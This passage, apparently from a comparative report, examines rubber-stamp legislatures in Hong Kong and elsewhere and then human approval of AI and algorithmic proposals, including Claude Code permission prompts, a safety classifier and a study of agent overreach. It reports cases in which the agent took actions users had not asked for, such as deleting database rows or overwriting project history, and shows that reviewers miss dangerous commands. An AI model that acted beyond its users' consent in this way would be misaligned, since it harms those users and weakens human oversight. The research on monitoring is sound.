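United Russia won 349 seats that September, according to Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026). Its previous record was 343, set in 2016, according to Meduza's *Russia’s ruling United Russia party is set for a record 355 seats* (2026), which was based on an earlier projection. The larger majority could help test the two accounts. The party can now lose more than 120 of its own votes and still pass an ordinary law, so it has less need to reward any single deputy, but ministries have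 as much reason as before to amend one another's bills.

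## Hong Kong's Legislative Council after the 2021 electoral overhaul

Hong Kong's Legislative Council (LegCo) makes laws for a city whose government answers to Beijing. Opposition members used to delay government bills for months, but LegCo has had no organised opposition since late 2020. This allows a comparison of the same legislature with and without an opposition. LegCo might constrain both Hong Kong's own government and the central government above it.

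### How the opposition left and the rules changed

The opposition left the Legislative Council before the electoral rules changed. In November 2020 the authorities disqualified four members, and 15 other pro-democracy members resigned in protest, according to Global Voices' *7 ways Beijing reduced democratic representation in Hong Kong’s elections* (2021). In March 2021 China's National People's Congress ordered a new electoral system, and all 167 Standing Committee members present voted for the details (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). The table, based on the Legislative Council Secretariat's *Legislative Council in figures* (2022), shows how the seats changed.

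| Who chooses the members | Seats before | Seats since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in geographical districts | 35 | 20 |
| Functional constituencies, mostly industries and professions | 35 | 30 |
| The Election Committee | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

Beijing loyalists dominate the Election Committee, which has 1,500 members from five sectors. Candidates for the Legislative Council now need nominations from every sector. A vetting committee then decides who may stand, using information from the national security police. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong electoral changes* notes that rejected candidates cannot appeal.

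In 2021 the vetting committee accepted 153 of 154 candidates. It rejected the other because they worked for the government, according to the official notice *153 LegCo candidates named* (2021). But people who expected the committee to reject them, or who couldn't get the required nominations, had little reason to apply. Turnout fell from 58% in 2016 to 30% in 2021.

### What changed inside the chamber

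The approval rate for government bills hardly changed after the 2021 overhaul. During the 2016–2021 term, the government presented 128 bills and LegCo passed 124, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). LegCo's annual reports show that the government withdrew three of the other four, including the 2019 extradition bill, and let one lapse. Members therefore seem not to have voted down any government bills in that term. In the next term, after the opposition had left, members passed 130 bills and defeated one, so the approval rate among bills put to a vote seems to have fallen slightly.

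Other figures changed much more. The table uses the Council's annual reports for 2018–19, 2020–21, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

| Session | Meetings | Hours | Government bills passed | Of these, amended | Budget amendments proposed by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 36 | 383 | 17 | 10 | 156 |
| 2020–21 | 49 | 342 | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| 2022 | 33 | 264 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| 2024 | 36 | 331 | 34 | 18 | 0 |
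| 2025 | 32 | 335 | 41 | 27 | 0 |

LegCo meetings averaged between 10 and 11 hours in both 2018–19 and 2025, but LegCo passed more than twice as many government bills in 2025. The difference is somewhat exaggerated because protesters broke into the building in July 2019 and forced LegCo to cancel that month's meetings.

The 2020–21 session helps to separate the effects of the opposition's departure from those of the new electoral rules. Members had won their seats under the old rules, but most of the opposition left within weeks of the session's start. LegCo then cleared a large backlog, and nobody proposed an amendment to the budget. The opposition's departure was apparently enough to speed up business, and the new rules made it very hard for them to return.

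The opposition had rarely won votes even when it held seats. In 2018 members proposed 230 amendments to the budget. LegCo's president allowed 65, and all of them failed, according to the Legislative Council's report for 2017–18. The 56 he allowed the next year failed too.

Opposition members could take up time by making long speeches, proposing many amendments and demanding quorum counts. A 2018 bill on border checks at a Hong Kong railway station took 45 hours in committee, 19 hours of public hearings and nearly 38 hours in the full Council. It passed unamended four and a half months after its introduction.

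Delay mattered more in 2019. Opponents of the extradition bill kept its committee from electing a chairman for four meetings. Huge crowds were protesting by the time the government tried to bypass the committee in June, and the government suspended the bill. The protesters deserve most of the credit, but the delay probably gave them more time to organise.

Dissent has also become harder to see. The South China Morning Post's *How did Hong Kong’s first ‘patriots-only’ Legislative Council perform?* (2025) found that 86% of the bills passed from 2022 to 2025 went through their final vote on a show of hands, compared with 62% in the previous term. Legislators held only 19 roll calls on government bills in those four years. Members of the pro-business Liberal Party supported the fewest of those bills.

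The same review put attendance at over 90%. But the newspaper Ming Pao checked video recordings of votes on 24 government bills early in the term and found fewer than half of the members present for 16 of them, according to Green Bean Media's *Election system breeds laxity in Legco*. Both figures could be right if members attended a meeting but left before the vote. Under the Legislative Council's rules, a meeting without a quorum stays valid unless someone points this out. Opposition members used to do so as a tactic, but loyal members have little reason to.

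Amendments declined less than open dissent. About 59% of the government bills passed in the two sessions from 2017 to 2019 had amendments. From 2022 to 2025 the government proposed more than 1,800 amendments to 65 bills, about half the number of bills passed. Andrew Leung, then LegCo's president, said in its report for 2025 that nearly half of these amendments responded to members' views.

Leung offered the figure as evidence that LegCo was not a rubber stamp, so he had a reason to credit members generously. Still, the government has kept changing its bills even though it faces no threat of defeat, as in Russia's Duma. Some bargaining also happens before there is a bill to amend, because officials now hold regular informal meetings with members. Tommy Cheung of the Liberal Party, who asked only five formal questions in four years, told the South China Morning Post that he asks officials directly.

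### The national security law of 2024

Article 23 of the Basic Law, the city's constitution, requires Hong Kong to pass its own national security law. The government first tried in 2003 but shelved the bill in the face of mass protests. A LegCo committee had met 29 times in three months to discuss it, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The second attempt took LegCo 12 days. Members passed the bill on 19 March 2024 by 89 votes to none, with no abstentions (Legislative Council, 2024). Leung voted too, although LegCo's president normally does not. His vote could not affect the result, so it served mainly to signal unity. The Japan Times (2024) noted that mainland media highlighted the unanimous vote, and that China's own NPC often has an abstention or two.

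The government proposed 91 amendments to the bill's 181 clauses after hearing the committee's views. The amendments may have constrained the city government on details, but their number does not show whether they made the law milder or harsher. There is no sign that anyone constrained Beijing. The law met a requirement that China's leaders had waited more than 26 years for Hong Kong to fulfil.

### The household waste charge

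In 2021, after the opposition had gone, LegCo passed a law to make residents pay for the rubbish they threw away. The government postponed the charge, eventually to 1 August 2024. That April, while officials were preparing to introduce it, a prominent pro-Beijing figure urged them to halt or delay it, and some LegCo members also asked them to shelve it.

On 27 May the deputy chief secretary, Warner Cheuk, told a LegCo panel that the waste charge would not start as planned. RTHK (2024), the public broadcaster, reported that he cited residents' worries, too few recycling facilities, extra work for cleaners and a weak economy. The South China Morning Post reported him as saying that as many as 80% of residents opposed a citywide start in August. The government later extended the pause until at least June 2027, according to The Standard's *HK keeps waste charging scheme on hold but eyes future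 revival*.

The city government clearly changed course, although the change does not appear in LegCo's voting record. How much LegCo contributed is less certain. Four-fifths of residents opposed the charge, so officials might have backed down even if no member had complained. They were also giving up a policy they had inherited, since LegCo passed the law before John Lee's government took office in 2022. Members' complaints perhaps made the unpopular policy easier to drop, but this does not show that they forced the government to back down.

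Beijing had no obvious stake in how Hong Kong charged for rubbish and did not publicly demand that the city keep the scheme. Loyal politicians could therefore side with the public without challenging the central government.

### The same-sex partnership bill

In September 2023 Hong Kong's top court ordered the government to create a legal framework recognising same-sex relationships, and gave it until 27 October 2025. According to Amnesty International, the government's bill covered only couples who had registered abroad, and gave them limited rights over medical decisions and arrangements after a partner's death.

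LegCo rejected the Registration of Same-Sex Partnerships Bill on 10 September 2025 by 71 votes to 14, with one abstention. It was the first bill LegCo had defeated that term, according to RTHK's *Lawmakers veto same-sex union recognition bill* (2025).

The vote constrained the city government only in that it blocked the scheme the government had proposed. But the government had proposed it because a court told it to, and may not have minded losing. Its ministers said they respected LegCo's decision and had no immediate plan to ask the court for more time. The couples and the court lost more than the government did, since the court's order was still unfulfilled seven weeks before the deadline.

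Leung called the episode an example of checks and balances and said the result reflected mainstream public opinion. The vote shows that members could oppose a government bill in large numbers, but not that they could defeat one the government badly wanted.

### The Council elected in December 2025

Voters chose a new LegCo on 7 December 2025 under the same rules. Starry Lee became its president, and a new code sets standards for members' conduct and performance.

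In July 2026 the new Council passed a bill on a border crossing at Huanggang, across the boundary in Shenzhen. The government published the bill on a Tuesday and introduced it on Wednesday. The committee finished examining it in one four-hour meeting on Thursday, according to RTHK's *Huanggang bill second reading to resume on Friday* (2026), and the Council passed it on Friday. *Hong Kong passes bill for Huanggang 'co-location' arrangement* (Au, 2026) describes this as the fastest scrutiny since the overhaul.

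The Huanggang bill contrasts sharply with the railway bill of 2018, but the railway bill was also more controversial. It let mainland officials apply mainland law inside Hong Kong, and members disagreed about whether that was constitutional. The Huanggang bill applied Hong Kong law to an area in Shenzhen, which is much easier for Hong Kong politicians to accept.

Beijing had also set the timetable. The NPCSC authorised the arrangement on 26 June, and the State Council had approved 31 July as the opening date. Hong Kong's security chief, Chris Tang, said the city had a duty to pass its law in time and that members were "working overtime" rather than skipping procedures, according to The Standard's *LegCo to fast track Huanggang Port bill before July 31 commissioning*.

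On 9 October, after three days of debate, members passed motions supporting Hong Kong's first five-year plan and thanking Lee, the chief executive, for his annual policy address. According to Hong Kong's Information Services Department, Lee said members had raised differing opinions, which the government would study. Before the overhaul, even the motion of thanks could fail, and the one LegCo passed in the 2017–18 session was the first in nine years.

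### Whether loyal members refuse only where Beijing is indifferent

One reading of these cases is that loyal legislators will reject a local government's proposals only when the real ruler does not care about the result.

| Measure | Beijing's visible stake | Response in LegCo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security law, 2024 | High | 89 votes to 0 | Passed in 12 days |
| Waste charge, 2024 | None | Some members urged delay | Shelved without a vote |
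| Partnership bill, 2025 | None | 14 votes to 71 | Defeated |
| Huanggang bill, 2026 | High | One four-hour committee meeting | Passed in the week of its introduction |

The pattern fits, but four cases with only one defeat are a weak test. Beijing's interest in the security law and the border crossing was public before LegCo acted, but its indifference to the other two measures is inferred from its silence. Officials may have told members privately what they preferred, and if Beijing wanted the partnership bill to fail, the 71 members who voted no were obeying it. As with Vietnam's railway, a fair test needs evidence of the leaders' position from before the vote.

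Another possible explanation is that members act on their own interests. The Liberal Party's record suggests that business representatives are more willing than others to withhold support from government bills, and many members who opposed the partnership bill may simply have disliked it. A vote on a proposal that Beijing openly wanted but that hurt local businesses would distinguish between the two explanations. If Liberal members voted against it, that would show that Beijing's wishes do not limit their dissent.

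They would gain little by defeating such a bill, however, because Beijing can act without LegCo. It imposed its own security law on Hong Kong in 2020 and rewrote the city's electoral system the next year. Rejecting a bill could therefore only delay China's leaders, but it could stop Hong Kong's, because the city government has no comparable way around a lost vote.

Delay can last for years. After the 2003 security bill failed, Beijing waited 17 years before imposing its own law. But that bill met organised opposition in LegCo and mass protests outside it. The loyal Council formed after the 2021 overhaul has not delayed anything that Beijing is known to have wanted.

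## What comparisons across many countries show

Studies of single countries can show who won a particular dispute, but not whether rulers with legislatures generally govern differently from rulers without them. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many regimes. They have mostly studied investment and expropriation, the seizure of private property by the government. A ruler can often gain a lot by taking over a profitable company, so if a legislature makes seizures rarer, it is probably constraining him on something he cares about.

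### Investment and growth

Joseph Wright's *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008) compared 121 authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2002. Wright reasoned that a ruler who depends on domestic investors has to convince them that he won't confiscate what they build, so he creates a "binding" legislature that can hold him to that promise. A ruler who gets his revenue from oil or minerals needs investors less. In Wright's account, he creates a non-binding legislature when his opponents become dangerous, and uses it to bribe some of them and divide the rest. Wright found that binding legislatures were associated with higher growth and more domestic investment, and non-binding ones with lower growth.

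We would expect these results if binding legislatures protect investors. But Wright also argues that the rulers who create such legislatures are those who most need investment, and these rulers have good reason to treat investors well even without one. Some of the extra growth may therefore come from the ruler's need for investment rather than from the legislature.

Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth (2014), in *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk*, accepted that authoritarian regimes with legislatures tend to have more investment but doubted that legislatures restrain rulers. Their summary for Good Authority reports a survey in which few investors thought these legislatures lowered their risk, while more thought a legislature increased the risk of unwelcome policy changes. Insurers that cover investors against expropriation did not rate countries with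 multiparty legislatures as any safer.

Countries with several parties in the legislature did score higher on protection against corporate insiders, such as a majority owner who takes the company's money for himself at the expense of smaller shareholders. The difference was about one point on a World Bank index of investor protection, on which the countries studied ranged from 1.7 to 9.3. Jensen and colleagues explain this by treating the legislature as a place where business interests bargain with one another over company law. The ruler gives up very little, since the law restrains shareholders and managers rather than the government. The law might still differ from the one he would have issued alone, but that is a much weaker constraint than being unable to seize an oil field.

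### Oil nationalisations

Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, argued that the overall result hid a difference between types of regime. They separated regimes based on a party or the military from those dominated by one person, among which they counted monarchies. Other powerful people might be able to use a legislature against the leader in a party or military regime, but a leader who dominates the regime has few rivals strong enough to do so.

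Wilson and Wright first reanalysed the insurers' ratings, keeping only the 51 of the original 75 countries that a standard classification counted as dictatorships in 2002. This removed Colombia, Turkey and Ukraine, among others. Party and military regimes with a legislature now came out almost two points safer on a seven-point scale than those without one, while in personalist regimes a legislature made almost no difference. However, only one of the 23 party and military regimes in this analysis had no legislature, so the two-point gap depends on how insurers rated that one country.

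Ratings of 64 countries for 2002 to 2008 showed a similar result, with a gap of about 1.4 points for party and military regimes and none for personalist ones. This evidence is somewhat better, but 85% to 92% of the party and military regimes had a legislature in any given year, so the comparison group without one was still very small.

Their analysis of actual nationalisations is more informative. It covers 2,886 country-years between 1961 and 2006, and governments nationalised oil companies in 61 of them.

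| Type of regime | Legislature | Country-years | With an oil nationalisation | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party or military | No | 463 | 25 | 5.4% |
| Party or military | Yes | 1,275 | 7 | 0.5% |
| Personalist or monarchy | No | 437 | 18 | 4.1% |
| Personalist or monarchy | Yes | 711 | 11 | 1.5% |

Nationalisation was rarer with a legislature in both types of regime. But these rates mix very different countries and decades, so Wilson and Wright also ran a regression. In simplified form, it assumes that

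$$y_{it} = \beta L_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + c_i + d_t + e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is 1 if country $i$ nationalised oil in year $t$ and 0 if it did not, and $L_{it}$ is 1 if the country had a legislature. $X_{it}$ stands for national income, population, oil revenue and the age of the regime. The term $c_i$ removes lasting differences between countries, $d_t$ removes changes that affected every country in the same year, and $e_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The estimate of $\beta$ therefore comes from comparing years with and without a legislature in the same country.

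For party and military regimes, $\beta$ was −5.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2 points. For personalist regimes it was +2.8 points, so having a legislature was associated with more nationalisation, the opposite of the pattern in the table. The personalist result is fragile, because a different way of allowing for lasting differences between countries reduced it to 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3, which is easily compatible with no effect. The result for party and military regimes held up under the same change of method.

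The direction of that result fits the comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Spain by Bonvecchi and Simison, who expect legislatures to refuse more where no faction dominates. Its size is harder to believe, because these regimes faced a risk of only 5.4% without a legislature, and a fall of 5.7 percentage points would leave the average one with a risk below zero. Regressions of this kind can produce impossible figures because they fit a straight line to events that either happen or don't.

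The nationalisations were also concentrated in a few places and years. Of the 61 nationalisations, 52 took place in the 1970s and 37 were in eight countries: Algeria, Ecuador, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All eight belonged to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, for at least part of that decade. The regression can control for a worldwide wave of nationalisation but not for one that spread mainly among OPEC members. Only seven nationalisations were by party or military regimes with a legislature, so a few more would change the results considerably.

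Governments can also take a company's property covertly, such as by forcing it to sell or to renegotiate its contract. Esberg and Perlman find that governments facing more political constraints may nationalise less but are nearly as likely to use covert methods. These methods are easier to justify and may not need the legislature's approval. A legislature might therefore change how a ruler takes over an oil field without stopping him, much as Brazil's generals could use a decree-law when they expected trouble in Congress.

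### Rulers choose when to have a legislature

The main objection to all these comparisons is that rulers decide whether to have a legislature. If they open one when they feel secure, years with a legislature will differ from years without one in many other ways, and any of those differences could explain why nationalisation is rarer in years with one.

Schuler and Westerland (2022), in *Reconsidering the Rubber Stamp Thesis*, apply this objection to party-based regimes. Schuler also wrote the sceptical account of Vietnam's Assembly. They argue that a new ruling party closes the legislature when it takes power and reopens it only once sure of dominating it, and that nationalising oil helps the party gain that dominance. On their account, closures and nationalisations tend to occur in the same years because both are part of consolidating power, so the lack of a legislature need not have caused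 the nationalisations.

A made-up example shows how closely this could imitate a real effect. Ten party regimes each last 30 years. Each spends its first 5 years without a legislature while it deals with its rivals, with a 6% chance per year of nationalising oil. It then opens an obedient legislature, and the chance falls to 0.5% per year for the next 25 years because the party already controls the oil it wanted. The yearly risk would be 5.5 percentage points lower with a legislature, even though the deputies had no influence. Comparing each country only with itself would not remove the error, since every country goes through both periods.

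Wilson and Wright's regression controls for the age of a regime, which should remove part of this problem. But some parties secure their position in two years and others need fifteen, so age is only a rough guide to how safe a ruling party feels.

Wilson and Wright also looked at whether an elected legislature already existed in the year before a leader took power, since a leader can't easily have arranged that to suit his plans for the oil industry. But inheriting a legislature raised the chance of having one later by only about 9 percentage points in party and military regimes, compared with 34 points in personalist regimes. The test is therefore weakest for the regimes in which legislatures seem to matter, and Wilson and Wright urge caution about treating its results as proof of cause and effect.

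Whether a leader inherits a legislature may be related to how secure the regime is. A leader who takes over from a colleague in a long-established party regime inherits both its legislature and its secure hold on power. If that security is what makes nationalisation less likely, the effect would still appear to come from the legislature in this test.

Schuler and Westerland instead compared evidence from individual cases using Bayesian methods, which measure how far a clue should shift belief from one theory to another. For two theories, $A$ and $B$, the rule is

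$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{clue})}{P(B \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid A)}{P(\text{clue} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a researcher finds party minutes that plan the closure of parliament and the seizure of the oil companies as a single programme. If such minutes would turn up in 60% of cases under the consolidation theory and 20% under the theory that legislatures prevent nationalisation, finding them triples the odds in favour of consolidation. The researcher has to estimate those percentages, and someone with different estimates could reach a different conclusion from the same minutes.

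Schuler and Westerland found support for their theory and concluded that legislatures constrain oil nationalisation less than many political scientists had come to think. The theory still leaves room for some constraint. A new party would be unlikely to bother closing a legislature that could cause it no trouble, so a legislature that was closed might have been a real obstacle, though one the party could remove, as Geisel did when he closed Brazil's Congress for two weeks in 1977. Whether such a legislature constrained the party depends on whether closing it had any drawbacks for the party.

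To separate the two theories, researchers would need cases in which a legislature opened or closed for reasons unrelated to the ruler's security. Such cases are rare, because few decisions matter more to a ruler's security. The link between legislatures and safer property is real, but until researchers find enough of these cases, it does not show that legislatures make property safer.

### Similar legislatures, different constraints

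Most of these studies record only whether a legislature exists. Meng argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* that legislatures and ruling parties are too common to explain why some authoritarian regimes last and others collapse, and illustrates this by comparing Tanzania with Guinea.

Tanzania and Guinea both became single-party states after independence. Each had regular elections and a National Assembly that met on schedule. Tanzania's first leader, Julius Nyerere, retired after the 1985 election and handed power to his chosen successor, and the same party still rules. Guinea's leader, Sékou Touré, died in 1984, and army officers seized power before the party could settle the succession. They then disbanded the party, dissolved the Assembly and abolished the constitution.

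Meng attributes the difference to factors outside the two assemblies. Tanzania's constitution came to include a two-term limit and named the vice-president as successor. Its presidents kept the important cabinet posts filled and seldom changed their vice-presidents. Touré's constitution had no term limit and no clear rule of succession. He left the posts of prime minister and defence minister vacant or abolished for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. The Assembly's only formal job was to endorse his laws and budget requests.

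Meng concludes that an institution constrains a leader only if it shifts real power to other people. A vice-president or defence minister can build up a following, and everyone knows whom to support if the president breaks his promises. This argument builds on Boix and Svolik's point that the ruler's allies need a credible threat of rebellion. It suggests that a cabinet may provide that threat more easily than an assembly of several hundred deputies.

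The comparison is good evidence that the existence of an assembly is a poor guide to whether a ruler is constrained. It is weaker evidence that Tanzania's rules restrained Nyerere, since he ruled for more than twenty years and the two-term limit mainly affected his successors. Meng's evidence also concerns how leaders leave office and whether the regime survives them, not whether anyone changed their policies. The problem of choice arises here too, in another form, because a leader who accepts a named successor may already be more willing than others to share power.

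A more detailed measure can at least distinguish Tanzania's assembly from Guinea's. *Contested or established?*, which compared 16 legislative powers in 181 countries from 1900 to 2017, found an average of 6.6 powers in party-based autocracies and 10.2 in democracies. Legislative powers varied most among the less democratic countries, which a measure of only whether a legislature exists would group together.

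Legislatures usually gained or lost their powers one at a time. Of 1,230 year-to-year changes in the number of powers, 987 involved a single power. Single-power changes made up 86% of losses and 76% of gains, and the few large jumps, such as from 2 powers to 10, were all gains. Studies that look only at openings and closures therefore miss most of the ways a legislature grows stronger or weaker.

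Some of those small changes may partly reflect how the comparison turned experts' graded judgements into yes-or-no answers. A slight shift in opinion about whether deputies could investigate a ruler might make a power appear or disappear in the data. Experts may also judge a legislature strong because they already know the ruler is weak. If so, a link between legislative powers and restrained government would partly reflect how the experts judged legislatures.

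### Budgets in 33 non-democracies

Budgets allow a comparison that doesn't depend on experts' opinions of a legislature's strength. In his article for The Conversation, Noble used data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on 33 non-democracies. About three quarters of the states that supplied data reported that spending figures changed, some up and some down, while the budget was in the legislature.

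This shows that authoritarian legislatures do not always pass budgets unchanged, but it does not show how much money they moved. The Supreme Soviet would have counted as having changed the budget, even though its additions were tiny.

The OECD figures also do not show who wanted the changes. A finance ministry may correct a forecast after submitting its budget, or two ministries may still be fighting over money, as Noble found in Russia. Governments supplied the answers, and those that replied may be more open than those that did not. The three-quarters figure therefore gives a reason to examine budgets in more countries, but it does not estimate how many legislatures constrain their governments.

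A better comparison would record the size, sponsor and reason for each change to a bill, and whether the government had opposed it. Argentina's military archive makes this possible for one regime, but few other authoritarian governments have left such complete files. This is partly why large comparisons rely on cruder measures.

### Why rulers tolerate some criticism

Large comparisons also show little about how deputies and rulers learn what they can get away with. Hummel studied this in *Mutual Restraint*, using deputies' votes and the success of bills in Kyrgyzstan's parliament between 2016 and 2020. She describes an unspoken bargain in which deputies keep their criticism mild or infrequent, and the regime does not punish them as long as little is at stake. Deputies can speak without losing their seats, while the regime learns what people want and keeps possible opponents inside parliament.

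The argument helps explain why dissent can last for years without growing. Chinese delegates who vote against a court's report but not the party leader's plans may be keeping a similar bargain.

The regime gives up less than the deputies do. It sets the limits on criticism and tolerates only criticism that does it little harm. This tolerance does not constrain policy, since without a parliament there would be no deputies to punish.

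*Explaining the failure of legislative agency*, which draws on interviews with deputies and on documents, is much more pessimistic about the same parliament. It finds that Kyrgyzstan's deputies neither opposed the executive nor acted independently of it between 2010 and 2020. This was unusual because Kyrgyzstan divided executive power between a president and a prime minister, and parliaments in similar countries had resisted attempts to concentrate power in one person.

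The two studies may be describing the same behaviour, since a deputy who holds back because he expects tolerance in return looks much like one who has no independence. The difference should appear when the ruler breaks the bargain, for example by punishing a mild critic. If deputies then become more hostile, the ruler had a reason to keep the bargain, but if they stay quiet, he had been restraining himself for his own convenience. In Kyrgyzstan, an uprising in 2020 ended the old balance of power before parliament had resisted in this way, and power then passed to a single network.

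## Three records of people approving nearly everything an AI or algorithm proposes

High approval rates also appear where people supervise AI systems and simpler algorithms. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approved 97% of its permission prompts. Clerks in Polish job centres accepted about 99% of the categories a computer proposed for unemployed people, and Spanish police officers kept about 95% of the computed risk scores for women who had reported domestic violence. The Claude Code record is the most informative because Anthropic also tested what people do when a prompt contains a command they should refuse.

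### What Claude Code users approved and refused

Under Claude Code's old default setting, many of the AI agent's actions, such as editing a file or running a command, each required a person's approval through a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later that year, in August, reports 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have asked for fewer things that users disliked.

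The approval rate leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so many users evidently did not want to read prompts at all.

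A rate of 97% would be unsurprising even if users read every prompt carefully, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 5 dangerous commands, and users refuse 30 of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons. Catching all 5 dangerous commands, rather than missing them all, would lower the approval rate only from 97% to 96.5%.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users rejected 39% of these plans. They were willing to refuse the agent when they cared about the question and could easily judge the answer. But rejecting a plan may only be a way of asking for changes, so the figure does not mean that 39% of plans were bad or unsafe. The plans might also help explain the 97%, because the commands that carry out a corrected plan should contain fewer surprises, much as a bill may pass easily after ministries have settled its text.

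### The test with a dangerous command

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

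Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

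The testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both checks on every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, they refused just 17% or so of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. The decline may also reflect differences among testers. Careless testers click through prompts quickly and reach the fiftieth sooner, so they may have made up more of the late group. Anthropic does not report whether it timed the swap at random.

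The low detection rate of 13.6% may not hold for developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own database has more reason to stop and knows more about what the command would do. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and a developer who uses Claude Code every day may have approved thousands of harmless prompts before a dangerous one appears. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obvious danger without noticing it, but weak evidence of how often real developers would catch one.

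### How good the classifier is

The classifier's 89% comes from a test that contained only dangerous commands, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier report also measured false alarms.

In the version Anthropic described there, reading files and editing those inside the project needed no check. Most other actions went to the classifier, which first made a quick yes-or-no decision that leaned towards blocking. It then reviewed any action it had flagged with more careful reasoning. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not sway its decisions.

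The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

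Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic has no figure for how many an attentive person would have caught. It wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was "arguably a regression", and that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August report instead compares the classifier with typical users, who are much easier to outperform.

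### Evidence from real sessions and another experiment

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. It scored how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

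This supports the tester study, but the two groups of sessions may have involved different people and different work. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that ran without a prompt because users' own broad rules allowed them. The classifier mode sets such rules aside, so part of the gap may come from commands that nobody reviewed rather than from prompts that people read badly.

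A smaller experiment found that people can refuse much more often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions an AI model passed to them, including all seven unnecessary ones.

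| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who decided everything | Approved by people a model consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
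| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% |

The first group blocked about 60% of the unnecessary actions, more than four times the testers' rate, even though its members had no professional software background. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so their overall approval rate was about 73%.

Several features of Yan's experiment made refusing easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Participants made at most 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave participants frequent reasons to refuse, and some, like the lounge pass, were a matter of taste. Yan did not vary these features separately, so it's unclear from the experiment which made people more attentive.

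Asking people less often did not make them stricter. The second group approved slightly more of the unnecessary actions than the first, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, and in 81% of those rules they chose to decide case by case. When those cases came up, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw.

### What Anthropic did with its findings

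Anthropic presented its August results as a reason to replace most permission prompts with the classifier. It also had a commercial interest in replacing them, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work longer. Business users of the classifier mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes than others, though more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

The classifier became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. People still receive some requests, and Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

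The approval rate alone could have meant that Claude's requests were rarely objectionable. The further evidence makes it likely that many users would also approve requests they should refuse. Both can be true, and users' readiness to approve matters most in the rare cases when a request is objectionable.

### Poland's categories for the unemployed

In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. A job-centre clerk interviewed each person and completed 24 questions, partly from information already on file. The computer scored each answer from 0 to 8 points and used the total to recommend a category. People in the third category could apply for very little help.

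Clerks could change the computer's chosen category before approving it. Tarkowski's *Poland* cites official data showing that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Later research on the system puts corrections below 4%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but by either figure clerks almost always kept the computer's choice.

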